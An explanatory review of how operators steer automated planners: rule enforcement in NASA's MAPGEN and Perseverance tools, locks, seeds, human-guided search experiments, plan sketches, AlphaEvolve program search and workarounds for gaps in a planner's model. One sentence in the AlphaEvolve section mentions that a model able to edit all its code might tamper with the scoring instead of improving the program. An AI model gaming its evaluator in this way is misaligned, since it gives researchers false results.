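Barrett and Starbird of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) argued that MAPGEN sometimes hindered simple changes because operators could not break a constraint even briefly. To swap two activities, operators often had to delete one, move the other, and put the first one back.

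Communication sessions caused a more dangerous version of this problem. Their times were fixed, and many activities could not overlap with them, so an operator could not push a chain of activities from one side of a session to the other. Some operators deleted the session, moved the chain and then restored the session, but forgetting to restore it would have been a major mistake.

Barrett and Starbird proposed enforcing only the constraints that currently hold. If the operator drops one activity on top of another, the software stops enforcing the rule against that overlap, and it can enforce the rule again once the operator separates them. Meanwhile, it keeps enforcing the other rules, so a violation in one part of the plan doesn't prevent work on the rest.

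They combined this with a set of commands, several of which are locks:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pin | Keeps an activity at its current start time |
| Freeze temporal relations | Keeps the gaps between selected activities, so that they move as a block |
| Freeze ordering relations | Keeps the order of selected activities but lets the gaps change |
| Unfreeze | Removes the constraints that a freeze added |
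| Jump | Moves selected activities until they are about to push or pull another one |
| Hop | Moves selected activities until one starts or ends at the same time as another activity starts or ends |

None of these commands involves a search, and each always has the same effect, so operators can predict what will happen. However, an operator may leave a rule broken, whereas MAPGEN kept the plan valid throughout. The commands are based on experience with the rovers, but Barrett and Starbird report no trial in which operators used them.

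The MAPGEN developers agreed with Barrett and Starbird that users sometimes needed to break rules, but disagreed mainly about the remedy. Bresina's group set out to improve the planner, while Barrett and Starbird thought much of the help could come without a planner. They kept active constraint enforcement, which operators had liked, and limited their argument to missions with tight deadlines and a lot of uncertainty. For an orbiter whose activities can be planned a week ahead, they thought operators would have time to run an optimiser and understand its plan.

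### Who plans what on Perseverance

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) traces the tools for NASA's Perseverance rover back to MAPGEN. For more than two years after the rover landed in February 2021, the ground team fixed the time of each activity in advance. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) explains that planning software on the rover took over on 5 October 2023. The software adjusts the schedule to current conditions and to how long activities actually take.

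People still decide what the rover does and when each activity may happen. They edit the plan together in COCPIT, a web application that continuously checks the plan against its constraints (NASA, *COCPIT Mars Perseverance Rover*). A scheduler on the ground, Copilot, adds heating and times for the computer to wake and shut down. The onboard planner then picks the start times. It revises the schedule 16 times a day on average, and by December 2025 it had run for more than 700 Martian days (Chien, 2026, *Trusted AI on Mars*).

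The main way to lock an activity is to give it a time window. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, call the shortest possible window a "pin". Operators can also require one activity to follow another. Within its window, an activity usually starts as early as possible, even when a later start would save energy. The flight software can handle a preferred time, much as MAPGEN's users had wanted, but the mission has left that feature off because it was not useful enough to justify the work of testing and adopting it.

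The Mars 2020 team started with many parts of the plan locked and then unlocked some. In the first phase, activities could start early or late and take more or less time, but their order was fixed. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, reports that this saved energy and won the staff's trust, but constrained the plan too much for the rover or its users to take full advantage of the software. In the second phase, the planner could reorder activities within the users' constraints and add optional ones if time and energy allowed. One optional activity, filming dust devils, ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

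Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the onboard planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. That figure covers the whole change from fixed times to onboard planning and doesn't isolate the effect of freeing the order of activities.

To plan a drive, people traditionally choose a series of waypoints, which work rather like locks on the route, and the rover's navigation software steers around obstacles between them. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the rover now makes nearly all its drives without direct human intervention.

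On two drives in December 2025, the language model Claude chose the waypoints for a NASA Mars rover. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that engineers kept most of the route but adjusted it in a narrow corridor, where images Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. They also checked the commands in a simulation before sending them. According to NASA, the rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

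### When locks go wrong

**Forgotten locks.** Suppose a dispatcher locks A to job 2 because A's licence for job 1 has expired. A renews the licence the next week, but the lock stays and adds two hours to every new plan. The plans look fine because they are valid and satisfy every instruction.

Temporary workarounds carry the same risk. Hazelrig and colleagues show a manual override for one of Perseverance's cameras, which users needed for only a month or two until the automation was updated. An interface should list every active lock with its author, reason and expiry date, and recalculate how much each lock worsens the plan every time the planner runs. It should also show the planner's own ordering choices separately, so the operator can tell which restrictions a person asked for.

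New facts can make a lock impossible to satisfy. If A is locked to job 2 and someone needed for that job is then injured, no plan can keep the lock. As with any conflict between constraints, the interface should show which lock and new fact conflict, and the drawbacks of each way to resolve it. Crosscheck, one of Perseverance's ground tools, shows staff why the scheduler could not place an activity, so they can change the plan before sending it.

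Conflicts are harder to resolve once the plan is on Mars, because a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive and the rover can't wait for an operator to lift a lock. Heating can delay an activity so much that it no longer fits its window, and the onboard planner drops it. Hazelrig's team found manual fixes tedious and hard to teach, so they preferred to automate them. One fix adds an artificial activity that makes the rover wake up and start heating earlier, which leaves slack for delays. For plans like these, an interface should show how close each activity is to the edge of its window and let the operator decide beforehand what the planner should drop if not everything fits.

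**Locks that leave little to improve.** Once a dispatcher has locked two of the three crews, the third has only one job left and the planner has nothing to do. With A on job 2 and C on job 3, it returns the 15-hour plan, which is the best available under those locks. A useful display would show what lifting each lock would save:

| Lock lifted | Best plan | Hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A2-B1-C3 | 15 | 0 |
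| A on job 2 | A1-B2-C3 | 10 | 5 |
| C on job 3 | A2-B3-C1 | 12 | 3 |
| Both | A1-B2-C3 | 10 | 5 |

The lock on C added no time when it was the only one, but now it adds three hours, so the interface has to recalculate the effect of each lock as locks accumulate. Each row requires another run of the planner. On a large problem, the operator might ask only about the locks that look most restrictive, and the time savings would only be estimates.

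Time windows can also become too narrow when software combines them. If one activity may run from 10:00 to 12:00 and another from 11:30 to 14:00, a group containing both has only the half hour from 11:30 to 12:00. Perseverance's tools originally combined windows this way to avoid breaking promises to the science teams. The teams found this too strict and accepted a looser rule that was expected to work 99% of the time.

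## How can a person start and steer the search?

A seed gives the planner a starting point but, unlike a lock, doesn't fix any part of the solution. A dispatcher who seeds the search with last week's assignments may therefore find none of them in the new plan. How much a seed affects the result depends on how the planner searches.

### When a good seed is a trap

Suppose the planner for the three crews uses local search. At each step it tries every swap of two crews' jobs, makes the one that saves the most hours, and stops when no swap saves any. The table gives the total hours after each possible swap:

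| Current plan | Hours now | Swap A and B | Swap A and C | Swap B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1-B2-C3 | 10 | 15 | 16 | 14 |
| A2-B3-C1 | 12 | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| A1-B3-C2 | 14 | 23 | 12 | 10 |
| A3-B1-C2 | 23 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

If the dispatcher starts the search from the 12-hour plan, it stops at once, because every swap makes that plan worse. Researchers call such a plan a local optimum. The 10-hour plan is only two swaps away, but the first would add at least two hours, and this search never accepts a swap that makes the plan worse.

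Starting from the 23-hour plan, the worst of the six, works better. The search swaps A and B to reach 14 hours, then B and C to reach 10. The 12-hour plan is the only one of the six that traps this search, even though it is the second best.

The rule for choosing swaps also matters. Swapping A and C in the 14-hour plan saves time too, so a planner that makes the first helpful swap it finds, instead of the best one, might make that swap and get stuck at 12 hours.

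Good seeds are still useful because local search never returns a plan worse than its seed, and on a large problem a good seed can save a lot of computation. But an operator who can run the search several times should start from a different plan each time, not always from the best one available.

### What an exact solver does with a seed

An exact solver keeps going until it has proved that no better plan exists, so a seed can't leave it stuck on an inferior one. One common method, branch and bound, divides the plans into groups and calculates a number of hours for each group that no plan in the group can beat. If that number is no better than the hours for the best plan found so far, the solver discards the whole group.

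With the 12-hour plan as a seed, it might go like this:

1. **A on job 3.** A needs 8 hours, and B and C need at least 4 each. No plan here can take less than 16 hours, so the solver discards both.
2. **A on job 1.** The limit is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 hours, which beats 12. The solver looks inside the group and finds the 10-hour plan.
3. **A on job 2.** The limit is 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 hours. That no longer beats the best plan, so the solver discards this group as well.

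The solver ends at 10 hours with any seed. A seed lets it discard groups of plans sooner and gives the operator a plan to use if time runs out. Some solvers also accept a partial seed and try to complete it before they start the search. An operator who wants the final plan to resemble the seed needs a lock or a penalty for changes.

### Human-Guided Search

Researchers at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories built a series of systems in which a person keeps restarting a local search from new seeds. *Human-Guided Simple Search* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2000) describes the first, which planned delivery routes. The computer found local optima, while the person picked promising regions of the solution space and helped the search escape from poor local optima.

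The researchers later turned this into a general toolkit. Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2009), in *Human-guided search*, survey eight applications, which include packing rectangles, placing labels on maps and ordering cars in a factory's paint shop. The screen always displays one current plan, and the person can do three kinds of things with it:

- **Edit it by hand.** The person can make any move that the search could make. The edit may make the plan worse, and in most of the applications it may even break a constraint.
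- **Run a search from it.** The person chooses an algorithm and watches the best score so far and how long ago the search found it. At any time they can bring that plan onto the screen or halt the search. They can also edit the plan while the search runs, then restart from the edited version.
- **Go back.** The system stores earlier plans, along with any that it computed before the session, and the person can return to any of them.

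Because every search starts from the current plan, each edit creates a new seed.

In job-shop scheduling, each job consists of operations on several machines, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Moving one operation by hand often made the whole schedule much longer. Small adjustments elsewhere could recover much of the lost time, but people had trouble finding them. Lesh, Lopes and colleagues (2003), in *Human-Guided Search for Jobshop Scheduling*, added an option that runs a quick search after every edit, looking only at single moves. The software first locks the operations the person has just moved, because the search might otherwise undo the edit. Holding down the shift key during the next edit keeps the operations moved earlier locked too.

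### Mobilities

The person can also restrict the search by giving each item in the plan high, medium or low mobility. Every move operates on one item and may alter others. For example, moving a customer from third to eighth place on a route operates on that customer, but also alters the five who shift up a place. The search may make a move only if the item it operates on has high mobility and none of the items it alters has low mobility.

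| Mobility | Can the search choose to move the item? | Can the item shift when another one moves? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | No | Yes |
| Low | No | No |

Low mobility is therefore an ordinary lock. Suppose seven items stand in order from 1 to 7, and the only possible move is to swap two neighbours. Item 3 has low mobility, 5 and 6 have medium mobility, and the others have high mobility. Nothing can pass item 3, so items 1 and 2 can only swap with each other, which gives two orders. Items 4 to 7 can take any order that keeps 5 ahead of 6, because those two can't swap directly, and there are twelve such orders. Together that makes 24 possible orders, out of 5,040 without mobilities. (Klau and colleagues give the total as 12, which seems to leave out the swap of items 1 and 2.)

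### Guided exhaustive search and guided tabu search

The first system used exhaustive search, which evaluates every allowed move, then every combination of two moves, then three, and so on. One version makes the first improvement it finds and starts again from there, and another keeps looking for the best improvement until the person stops it. Starting from the 12-hour crew plan, the search finds no single swap that helps, so it tries pairs of swaps and reaches the 10-hour plan.

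The number of possible swap sequences grows quickly with their length. Ten crews allow 45 swaps and 91,125 sequences of three swaps. If the person leaves only four crews free to move, there are 6 swaps and 216 sequences of three. Setting mobilities this way lets the search look several moves ahead in the part of the plan where the person expects an improvement.

Tabu search gets out of a local optimum differently. At each step it makes the best allowed move, even if that makes the plan worse, and for a while it forbids moves that would take it straight back. The version in Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2002), *Human-Guided Tabu Search*, does this by changing mobilities:

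1. All three crews start with high mobility in the 12-hour plan. The best swap is A with C, which raises the total to 14 hours.
2. The algorithm sets A and C to medium for a fixed number of steps, so they can't swap back.
3. B still has high mobility and can swap with either of them. Swapping B with C gives the 10-hour plan.
4. Since this is a new best plan, the algorithm restores the mobilities that the person originally chose.

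If the algorithm keeps moving the same few items, it sets the ones it has moved most often to medium for one step, so that it has to move something else. The person controls this with a threshold between 0 and 1. The developers first tried a weight that traded variety against the score, as in many tabu algorithms, but users had trouble understanding it.

The threshold makes a big difference even when nobody guides the search. On a problem of drawing diagrams with few crossing lines, five minutes of tabu search left an average of 85 crossings with the threshold at 0, 37.9 at 0.8, and 43.4 at 0.9.

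### Experiments on delivery routes

The routing problem was to serve 100 customers with as few trucks as possible, given each truck's capacity and the hours when customers accept deliveries. The system first spent 90 minutes computing promising plans. People then guided the exhaustive search for another 90 minutes, and their solutions averaged 11.88 trucks. The same algorithm averaged 12.06 after running alone for 20 hours. According to the 2009 survey by Klau and colleagues, the guided result matched the best result from any single algorithm up to 1999, while the best known solutions from all sources averaged 11.5.

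This comparison doesn't show which of the person's actions helped, so Scott, Lesh and Klau tested three of those actions separately in *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization* (2001). Their three participants were software professionals and computer science graduate students, all with at least eight hours' practice on the system.

Participants did best at **halting a search**. They watched a search that could run for two minutes and stopped it when they thought it had made most of its gains. On average, they stopped after a little under a minute, with 74% to 81% of the improvement possible in the full two minutes. Always stopping at 60 seconds would have achieved 68%, and reaching 80% with a fixed stopping time would have taken 90 seconds.

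**Setting mobilities** had mixed results. Participants' searches improved 63% of the schedules, compared with 50% for searches with every customer free to move. During the first 30 to 40 seconds, all three participants' searches did much better than the unrestricted one, but by the end of two minutes only one participant's still did. A narrow search probably runs out of improvements within its limits. Scott and colleagues suggest a system could gradually loosen the person's restrictions as a search continues.

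**Spotting customers worth moving** was the hardest task. About 11% of customers were part of some change that would have improved the schedule. Participants picking them out by eye were right 16%, 19% and 9% of the time, the last slightly worse than chance. One participant called the task "brutal". The feedback marked the right customers but not where they should have gone, which made it hard to learn from mistakes.

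Two novices later trained for two hours and then practised setting mobilities on about 40 schedules each. Their searches improved 68% of the schedules, compared with 56% for unrestricted searches. The two novices tended to succeed on different schedules. In more than half the cases, their scores differed by at least half the largest improvement that any search had found. Two people working on the same plan might therefore do better than one, though Scott and colleagues did not test this.

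### Ten minutes with a person, or an hour without

The main experiment in the 2002 tabu study used two of the study's four problems. In Delivery, a driver must deliver as many packages as possible within a fixed distance. In Crossing, the aim is to rearrange the points of a diagram so that fewer lines cross. Seven students trained for two to four hours, then completed 80 ten-minute trials, half with guided tabu search and half with guided exhaustive search. The researchers also ran unguided tabu search on the same problems for two and a half hours.

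The table compares ten minutes of guided tabu search with increasing amounts of unguided tabu search, over 20 trials per problem:

| Unguided time | Delivery: guided better | Delivery: guided worse | Crossing: guided better | Crossing: guided worse | Crossing: tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16 | 4 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 minutes | 10 | 10 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| 60 minutes | 8 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
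| 150 minutes | 4 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

On average, unguided search needed 61 minutes to match ten guided minutes on Delivery and 79 minutes on Crossing. Klau and colleagues summarise this as ten guided minutes matching about seventy unguided ones, but the results varied widely. On Delivery, unguided search had overtaken half of the guided results after 20 minutes. On Crossing, it still hadn't caught up in nine of the 20 trials when the researchers stopped it. When guided search lost on Crossing, it usually lost by more than it won by elsewhere.

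People also did better with tabu search, the stronger algorithm, and their guidance didn't make up for a weak one. Unguided tabu search took only 29 minutes on Delivery and 25 on Crossing to match ten minutes of guided exhaustive search.

The comparison between human and machine time is out of date, because the researchers ran unoptimised code on a 1,000 MHz computer. A current machine would finish that hour of searching much faster, but it would not shorten the ten minutes of a trained person's attention. Standard diagram-drawing methods were also a slightly stronger baseline than unguided tabu search. They averaged 36.6 crossings on the same problems, compared with 37.9 for five minutes of tabu search.

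In a second experiment, experienced users tried to improve plans that had already had five hours of unguided search. Lower scores are better, and the last three columns give the average number of points that each approach took off the starting score:

| Problem | Starting score | 30 guided minutes | 5 more unguided hours | 10 more unguided hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery (4 trials) | 61.46 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
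| Crossing (8 trials) | 253.13 | 2.00 | 1.63 | 2.38 |
| Job shop (6 trials) | 958 | 5.67 | 4 | 4 |

The paper concludes that people achieved more in half an hour than the computer did in ten hours. That holds for Delivery and job-shop scheduling, but on Crossing the computer had the better average because it found a much better plan in one case. The gains from human guidance were all under 1%, and the users included some of the researchers.

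### What people did that the search did not

Klau's group noticed that when the search got stuck, users often made several changes by hand that worsened the score, then restarted the search from there. They sometimes used mobilities to stop it from returning to the old plan. Most attempts failed, but a series of them often produced a new best plan. Efficient users planned their next attempt while the computer worked on the current one.

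The useful edits tended to be groups of moves that help only when made together. In Delivery, a good strategy was to remove a whole cluster of customers far from the route and give them low mobility. The search would not readily produce this change, because removing only one or two of them barely shortens the route. In job-shop scheduling, users moved several operations earlier or later together to give a machine more room.

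People could sometimes reach plans that the algorithm could not. The packing software put rectangles into a strip one at a time, each as low and then as far left as it would go, and tried many orders. People froze the parts that already fitted well, ran the search on the rest, and rearranged rectangles in ways that no order would have produced. After the computer had spent two hours on each of 15 standard problems, users needed about 15 minutes on average to get 1% closer to the optimum. The comparison slightly favoured the users, because they had a target score and the computer did not.

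People found it difficult to guide the folding of simplified protein chains, perhaps because the geometry is unintuitive. But while trying to make manual editing less tedious, the researchers came up with a new kind of move, in which shifting one link pulls its neighbours along. With that move, the automatic search found new best solutions to the three longest test problems in the literature. In this case, improving the algorithm helped more than having users steer it.

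### Criticism of these studies

Klau and colleagues wrote in 2002 that their goal was to show that "some people can guide search, not that most people can." Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens quoted this line in a 2005 paper for the ICAPS *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling*. They saw it as typical of a field that had tried to show that human guidance can help but understood little about how. They argued that researchers now needed to ask when it helps, and by how much.

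The paper lists seven weaknesses in how researchers evaluated these systems:

- They had no precise terms for telling one kind of system or application from another.
- They pursued many goals, some of which overlapped or conflicted.
- They had no clear measures of progress.
- They had few ways of organising results from different studies.
- Without precise terms and measures, they struggled to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute.
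- They had no standard procedure for testing a new system.
- Each study had to deal with too many variables at once.

Kirkpatrick's group praised the experiment by Scott and colleagues for its strong controls, but pointed out that the participants were not routing specialists. The experiment therefore tested general skills such as visual perception, not professional knowledge. The tabu study, which used students, has the same limitation. All of these experiments also scored plans by the objective the computer already had. If a dispatcher had rejected a short route because of a flooded road, that would have counted as a failure.

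### Sketching part of a plan

A seed can be incomplete. PASSAT, a planning system from the research institute SRI International, lets the user list a few tasks and helps fill in the rest. Myers, Jarvis and colleagues call this a plan sketch in *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*. The tasks can be partly specified, and some can be much more general than others. In a hostage rescue, for instance, an officer might specify the landing zone and the evacuation vehicle, but not how the team reaches the building.

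PASSAT has a library of templates, which break a task into smaller ones according to standard procedures or earlier plans. It searches for ways to fit the officer's tasks into these templates. Each way produces an outline that contains the sketch and everything that follows from it but leaves other decisions open. The officer chooses an outline, and PASSAT lists the tasks that still need work.

*Abductive Completion of Plan Sketches* describes an earlier SRI system that first worked out the user's probable goals and then completed the plan to meet them. The system could handle a sketch only if the templates allowed at least one way to complete it. Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2003) removed this restriction in *A Mixed-initiative Framework for Robust Plan Sketching*. When a sketch has no valid completion, PASSAT identifies the problems and suggests repairs, and the user decides what to do.

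The user should decide whether to overrule a constraint, because the fault may lie in the templates. PASSAT is intended for work too complex to model fully, such as special operations and disaster relief. A user can therefore overrule one after receiving newer information, or when the constraint is too strict for the situation.

A sketch constrains the result more than an ordinary seed does. Local search may discard every part of its starting plan, but PASSAT keeps the sketched tasks unless the user agrees to change them. So the sketch works partly as a lock, although the user can write it before any complete plan exists.

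### Seeding a search for programs

Researchers also use seeds in systems where language models search for better computer programs. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a person starts a run by supplying instructions, a starting program, and an evaluator that scores programs. A language model then proposes changes to the code, the evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes. Many of the programs that such systems improve are planners, such as schedulers.

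The person also marks which blocks of the starting program the model may rewrite, and the rest stays fixed. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for programs that imitate how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. The seed was a few lines of code that gave all three choices the same probability. AlphaEvolve could replace that strategy, but every new program had to take the same inputs and return the same kinds of outputs so that the researchers could test them all in the same way. Fixing parts of the code also makes cheating harder, because if a model can edit everything, tampering with the scoring may be easier than improving the program.

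The best evidence on seeds comes from Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, who tried three open-source systems of this kind on ten computing problems. They found that seeds can be too weak or too strong:

- **Too weak.** One task was to reorder a table of data so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier work. Starting from a program that left the columns as they were, the search stagnated. Starting from the best published method, it found a program that ran three times as fast.
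- **Too strong.** Another task was to finish a job by a deadline on cheap cloud computers that can become unavailable at any time. A simple seed led to better results than a more sophisticated one, which restricted the search.

Cheng's team recommend starting from three to five different programs. On the table task, the search kept several separate populations of programs. When all of them started from the best published method, the combined score for speed and quality never rose above 0.74. With varied seeds, one population reached 0.7755. Similarly, in the crew example, the second-best plan was the worst place to start. These results from individual tasks don't give a general rule for how good a seed should be.

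A language model may also supply its own starting point. In a scheduling task, Cheng's team gave the search a seed that put database transactions in random order, and the search arrived at the best published algorithm. They suspect that this algorithm was in the model's training data.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) examines how much the search itself contributes, using small programs that control mobile networks. It compares three methods, each allowed 64 proposals from a language model: simply prompting for programs, evolving them from scratch, and evolving them from a seed. Simple prompting gained little after the first few proposals, while evolution kept finding improvements. The 64 proposals didn't include the work of writing the seeds, so a comparison like this understates the effort that seeding takes.

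### Giving the search advice

AlphaEvolve has nothing like mobilities for redirecting a search. According to *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026), a person can steer it only through the text of the prompt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve always performed much better on a mathematical problem when its user was an expert on it, and that insightful advice in the prompt almost always improved the results significantly. The researchers formed this impression over many problems, without a controlled comparison. They also noticed that AlphaEvolve got as much as it could out of a piece of advice while keeping its gist, which suggests that bad advice could hold a search back.

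Cheng and colleagues saw this happen. In the transaction task, a hint about processing transactions in batches pushed the search towards poor designs, and without the hint it found a method that was 30% faster. On two other tasks, hints rescued searches that had stopped improving:

| Task | Progress stopped after | Hint | Gain after the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a model's work among processors | 12 rounds | Allocate in proportion to demand | 28% |
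| Copying data between clouds cheaply | 8 rounds | Share routes between destinations | 48% |

Searches that continued without the hint made no further progress. Cheng's team therefore advises describing only the problem at first, and adding a specific suggestion once the score has stopped rising. The students in the 2002 tabu study developed much the same habit, letting the search run for a minute or two, while it was making its biggest gains, before intervening.

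## How can an operator add what the algorithm left out?

A seed or a hint can help a planner search its model, but searching cannot supply what the model lacks. The model may be missing a fact, such as a road closure, or a goal, such as sharing the work fairly. Sometimes the software cannot represent the problem at all, and the operator must know how to get a usable plan from it anyway. These gaps require different inputs, and an operator who picks the wrong one may get a bad plan, or a good plan only by luck.

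### Facts, goals and know-how

Suppose again that crew A has no licence for job 1, but nobody has entered this in the model. The planner returns the unusable 10-hour plan instead of the 12-hour one:

| Plan | Crew A | Crew B | Crew C | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1-B2-C3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| A2-B3-C1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Some planners let the operator change how much each part of the objective counts. Giving some crews' hours more weight than others' can't make the 12-hour plan beat the 10-hour one unless a weight is negative, because no crew works less in the 12-hour plan. With weights a, b and c, the 10-hour plan scores 3a + 4b + 3c and the 12-hour plan scores 4a + 4b + 4c, a difference of a + c. To get the 12-hour plan, the dispatcher has to enter the fact itself by taking job 1 off the list of jobs that A can do.

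Now suppose that A does have a licence, and the dispatcher wants all three crews to work about the same number of hours. The planner has all the facts, but its objective leaves out this goal. The dispatcher could add k hours to the score for every hour of difference between the longest and the shortest working day. The 10-hour plan then scores 10 + k and the 12-hour plan still scores 12, so the planner switches to it once k is more than 2.

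This setting keeps A off job 1 only by coincidence, though a dispatcher worried about the licence might think it solves that problem too. If job 2 took A seven hours instead of four, A2-B3-C1 would take 15 hours with a difference of three, and the planner would put A back on job 1 however large k was.

If the software has no place to record licences, a dispatcher who understands the planner can keep A off job 1 by entering 99 hours as the time A needs for it. Both plans that put A on that job then take more than 100 hours, so the planner returns the 12-hour plan. But this leaves a false number in the table, which may mislead a colleague or end up in a report on how fast the crews work.

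### Rough and uncertain facts

Operators often know a fact only roughly, so Roth and colleagues designed their military transport tool to accept rough descriptions, such as the total weight of a cargo. In the announcement *Rapid Course-of-Action Analysis Capability Transitions to USTRANSCOM*, Wampler (2012) describes staff sketching routes on the screen while the software calculates in the background and responds within seconds. Wampler says an analysis that used to take hours or days now takes minutes, but gives no measurements. The US Transportation Command began using the tool in September 2011.

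If a user enters only a rough figure, such as 500 tons, the software has to assume what the cargo consists of, and 500 tons of vehicles may need different aircraft from 500 tons of food. The tool therefore shows users the assumptions and planning factors in its model. McDermott and colleagues also want both the user and the software to be able to update the problem description as details emerge, so that better figures replace rough ones.

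A fact can also be uncertain. Reardon, Zhang and Fink (2018), in *Shaping of Shared Autonomous Solutions With Minimal Interaction*, studied a robot that searches an area for targets and can travel only a limited distance. The model divides the map into cells and gives each cell i a probability p(i) that it contains a target. If the robot spots a target in a cell it can see with probability γ, the score of a route is

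the sum of γ · p(i) over all the cells that the robot sees along the way,

counting each cell once. A person who suspects that someone is hiding near a certain building raises the probabilities there, and the planner looks for a new route. With γ at 0.9, raising one cell from 0.1 to 0.5 lifts its contribution from 0.09 to 0.45. The planner may still skip that cell if the detour would use up too much of the robot's range. A hard constraint would have forced the visit.

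Reardon's group thought it impractical for people to describe everything they know about where targets might be. Their operators give a partial hint, look at the new route, and give another hint if they want. In simulation, routes planned with hints found more targets than routes without them, and the results varied less. When the researchers counted each hint and each round of replanning against the result, they found a trade-off, so an operator can give too many hints as well as too few.

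### Working around a gap in the model

An operator may know a fact that the planner's model has no variable for. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, Singh, Miller and Reid (2021) tested whether people could work around such gaps. Their planner directed unmanned aircraft that had to photograph unidentified vessels, visit friendly sites and sometimes deliver pallets. It worked from one model of the situation, and the researchers scored its plans in a second model that included things the first left out.

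The 24 participants came from defence science, government and other backgrounds, and more than half had a qualification in computer science. In each of six tasks, they saw the planner's original plan on a map, then received an "intelligence update" that the planner could not represent. One update reported fog in two cells of the map. The planner did not model fog, so an instruction to avoid it would not have worked. Participants drew up their own plan and also wrote, in ordinary English, what they would tell the planner to make it produce that plan.

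The researchers translated these instructions by hand into soft constraints in temporal logic, which took about 30 minutes for the six tasks. The participants could change what the planner should achieve but not its model of how actions work. Singh and colleagues thought editing the model would be too difficult and error-prone for operators under time pressure.

Each goal or preference that a plan met earned 20 points, each pair of preferences in the right order earned 10, and each action cost 1. The table gives the expected scores:

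| Update | Original plan | With participants' instructions | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog over part of the area | 72 | 80.9 | 83 |
| One target friendly, another armed with missiles | 65 | 70.7 | 87 |
| Strong headwind for one aircraft | 76 | 85.8 | 92 |
| One aircraft out of service, one target friendly | 63 | 67.3 | 68 |
| Two aircraft low on fuel | 53 | 58.7 | 70 |
| Supplies in an uncertain location | 70 | 76.9 | 80 |

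The average improvement was 10.2%. Out of 144 attempts, only nine failed to improve the plan, and only one made it worse, because the participant had misunderstood the update. Across the six tasks, the instructions achieved about half of the possible gain. They achieved the least in the missile and low-fuel tasks, perhaps because people had to weigh a risk against rewards whose size they didn't know.

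The original plans did not account for any of the updates, so the 10% reflects the value of the new information as well as the participants' skill. The study also didn't compare temporal logic with any other way of entering a workaround. It does show that people who understand a problem can often work around something the model leaves out without changing the model.

On average, the planner's new plans scored almost the same as the participants' own plans, but the averages differed more on two tasks. In the fog task, many participants sent an aircraft to a clear cell to take its photograph, which left it three cells from its next stop. Most of them had told the planner only where not to take the photograph, and the planner found another clear cell one step from the stop. In the missile task, the participants' own plans scored 73.8 and the planner's 70.7, because the instructions did not control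 the aircraft as intended. Participants never saw the resulting plans, so they could not correct their instructions.

Singh's group sorted the instructions into two types. Control constraints are explicit commands, such as "go to this cell, then take the picture", while declarative constraints specify only what must be true, such as "aircraft 1 takes all the photographs". Participants wrote 32 control constraints and 112 declarative ones, and wrote more declarative ones in later tasks. The plans also became less like what participants expected. On average, the planner's version left out 5.5 actions from a participant's own plan in the first three tasks and 6.5 in the last three.

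The paper attributes this change to declarative constraints, which leave more decisions to the planner. That is plausible, but a direct comparison of the two types found no significant difference in how closely the plans matched. The later tasks also involved different problems, which may explain some or all of the increase.

The wording of an instruction also affected how long the planner took. The average time rose from about half a second to 55 seconds, mostly because of the headwind task. In that task, the planner took 1.1 seconds when told which target each aircraft should photograph, but 185 seconds when told that one aircraft should photograph both. Singh and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the planner, but an operator in a hurry would still have to know which kind of request to avoid.

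### Changing the goals during a mission

Priorities can change while a plan is under way. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, gave operators control over the scheduling algorithm's objective. In a simulation, each operator supervised two unmanned aircraft, an unmanned boat and an armed unmanned aircraft. The vehicles searched for and tracked targets, and the operator identified each target and had to approve every weapon launch. Each vehicle bid on the tasks that would most improve its own schedule, and the highest bidder got the task.

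The adjustable objective had five parts:

- covering as much unexplored area as possible
- carrying out searches that the operator had requested
- tracking known targets
- destroying hostile targets
- saving fuel

Selected parts had a weight of 1 and unselected parts had a weight of 0.05, except for destroying targets, which had a weight of 0 when unselected so that the planner would not schedule an attack without permission. The researchers offered only "on" and "off" because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

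Thirty students and researchers took part, ten with each version of the software. One version had a fixed objective, another let operators select one goal at a time, and the third let them select any combination. Everyone flew two 20-minute missions, one with the same orders throughout and one with new orders every five minutes. These changing orders progressed from searching widely without destroying anything to destroying every hostile target.

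| | Fixed objective | One goal at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average changes to the objective per mission | None possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Planning sessions with at least one change | None possible | 66.8% | 35.5% |
| Operators who destroyed a target against orders | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The three groups did not differ significantly in the area they searched or in how many targets they found, tracked and destroyed. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

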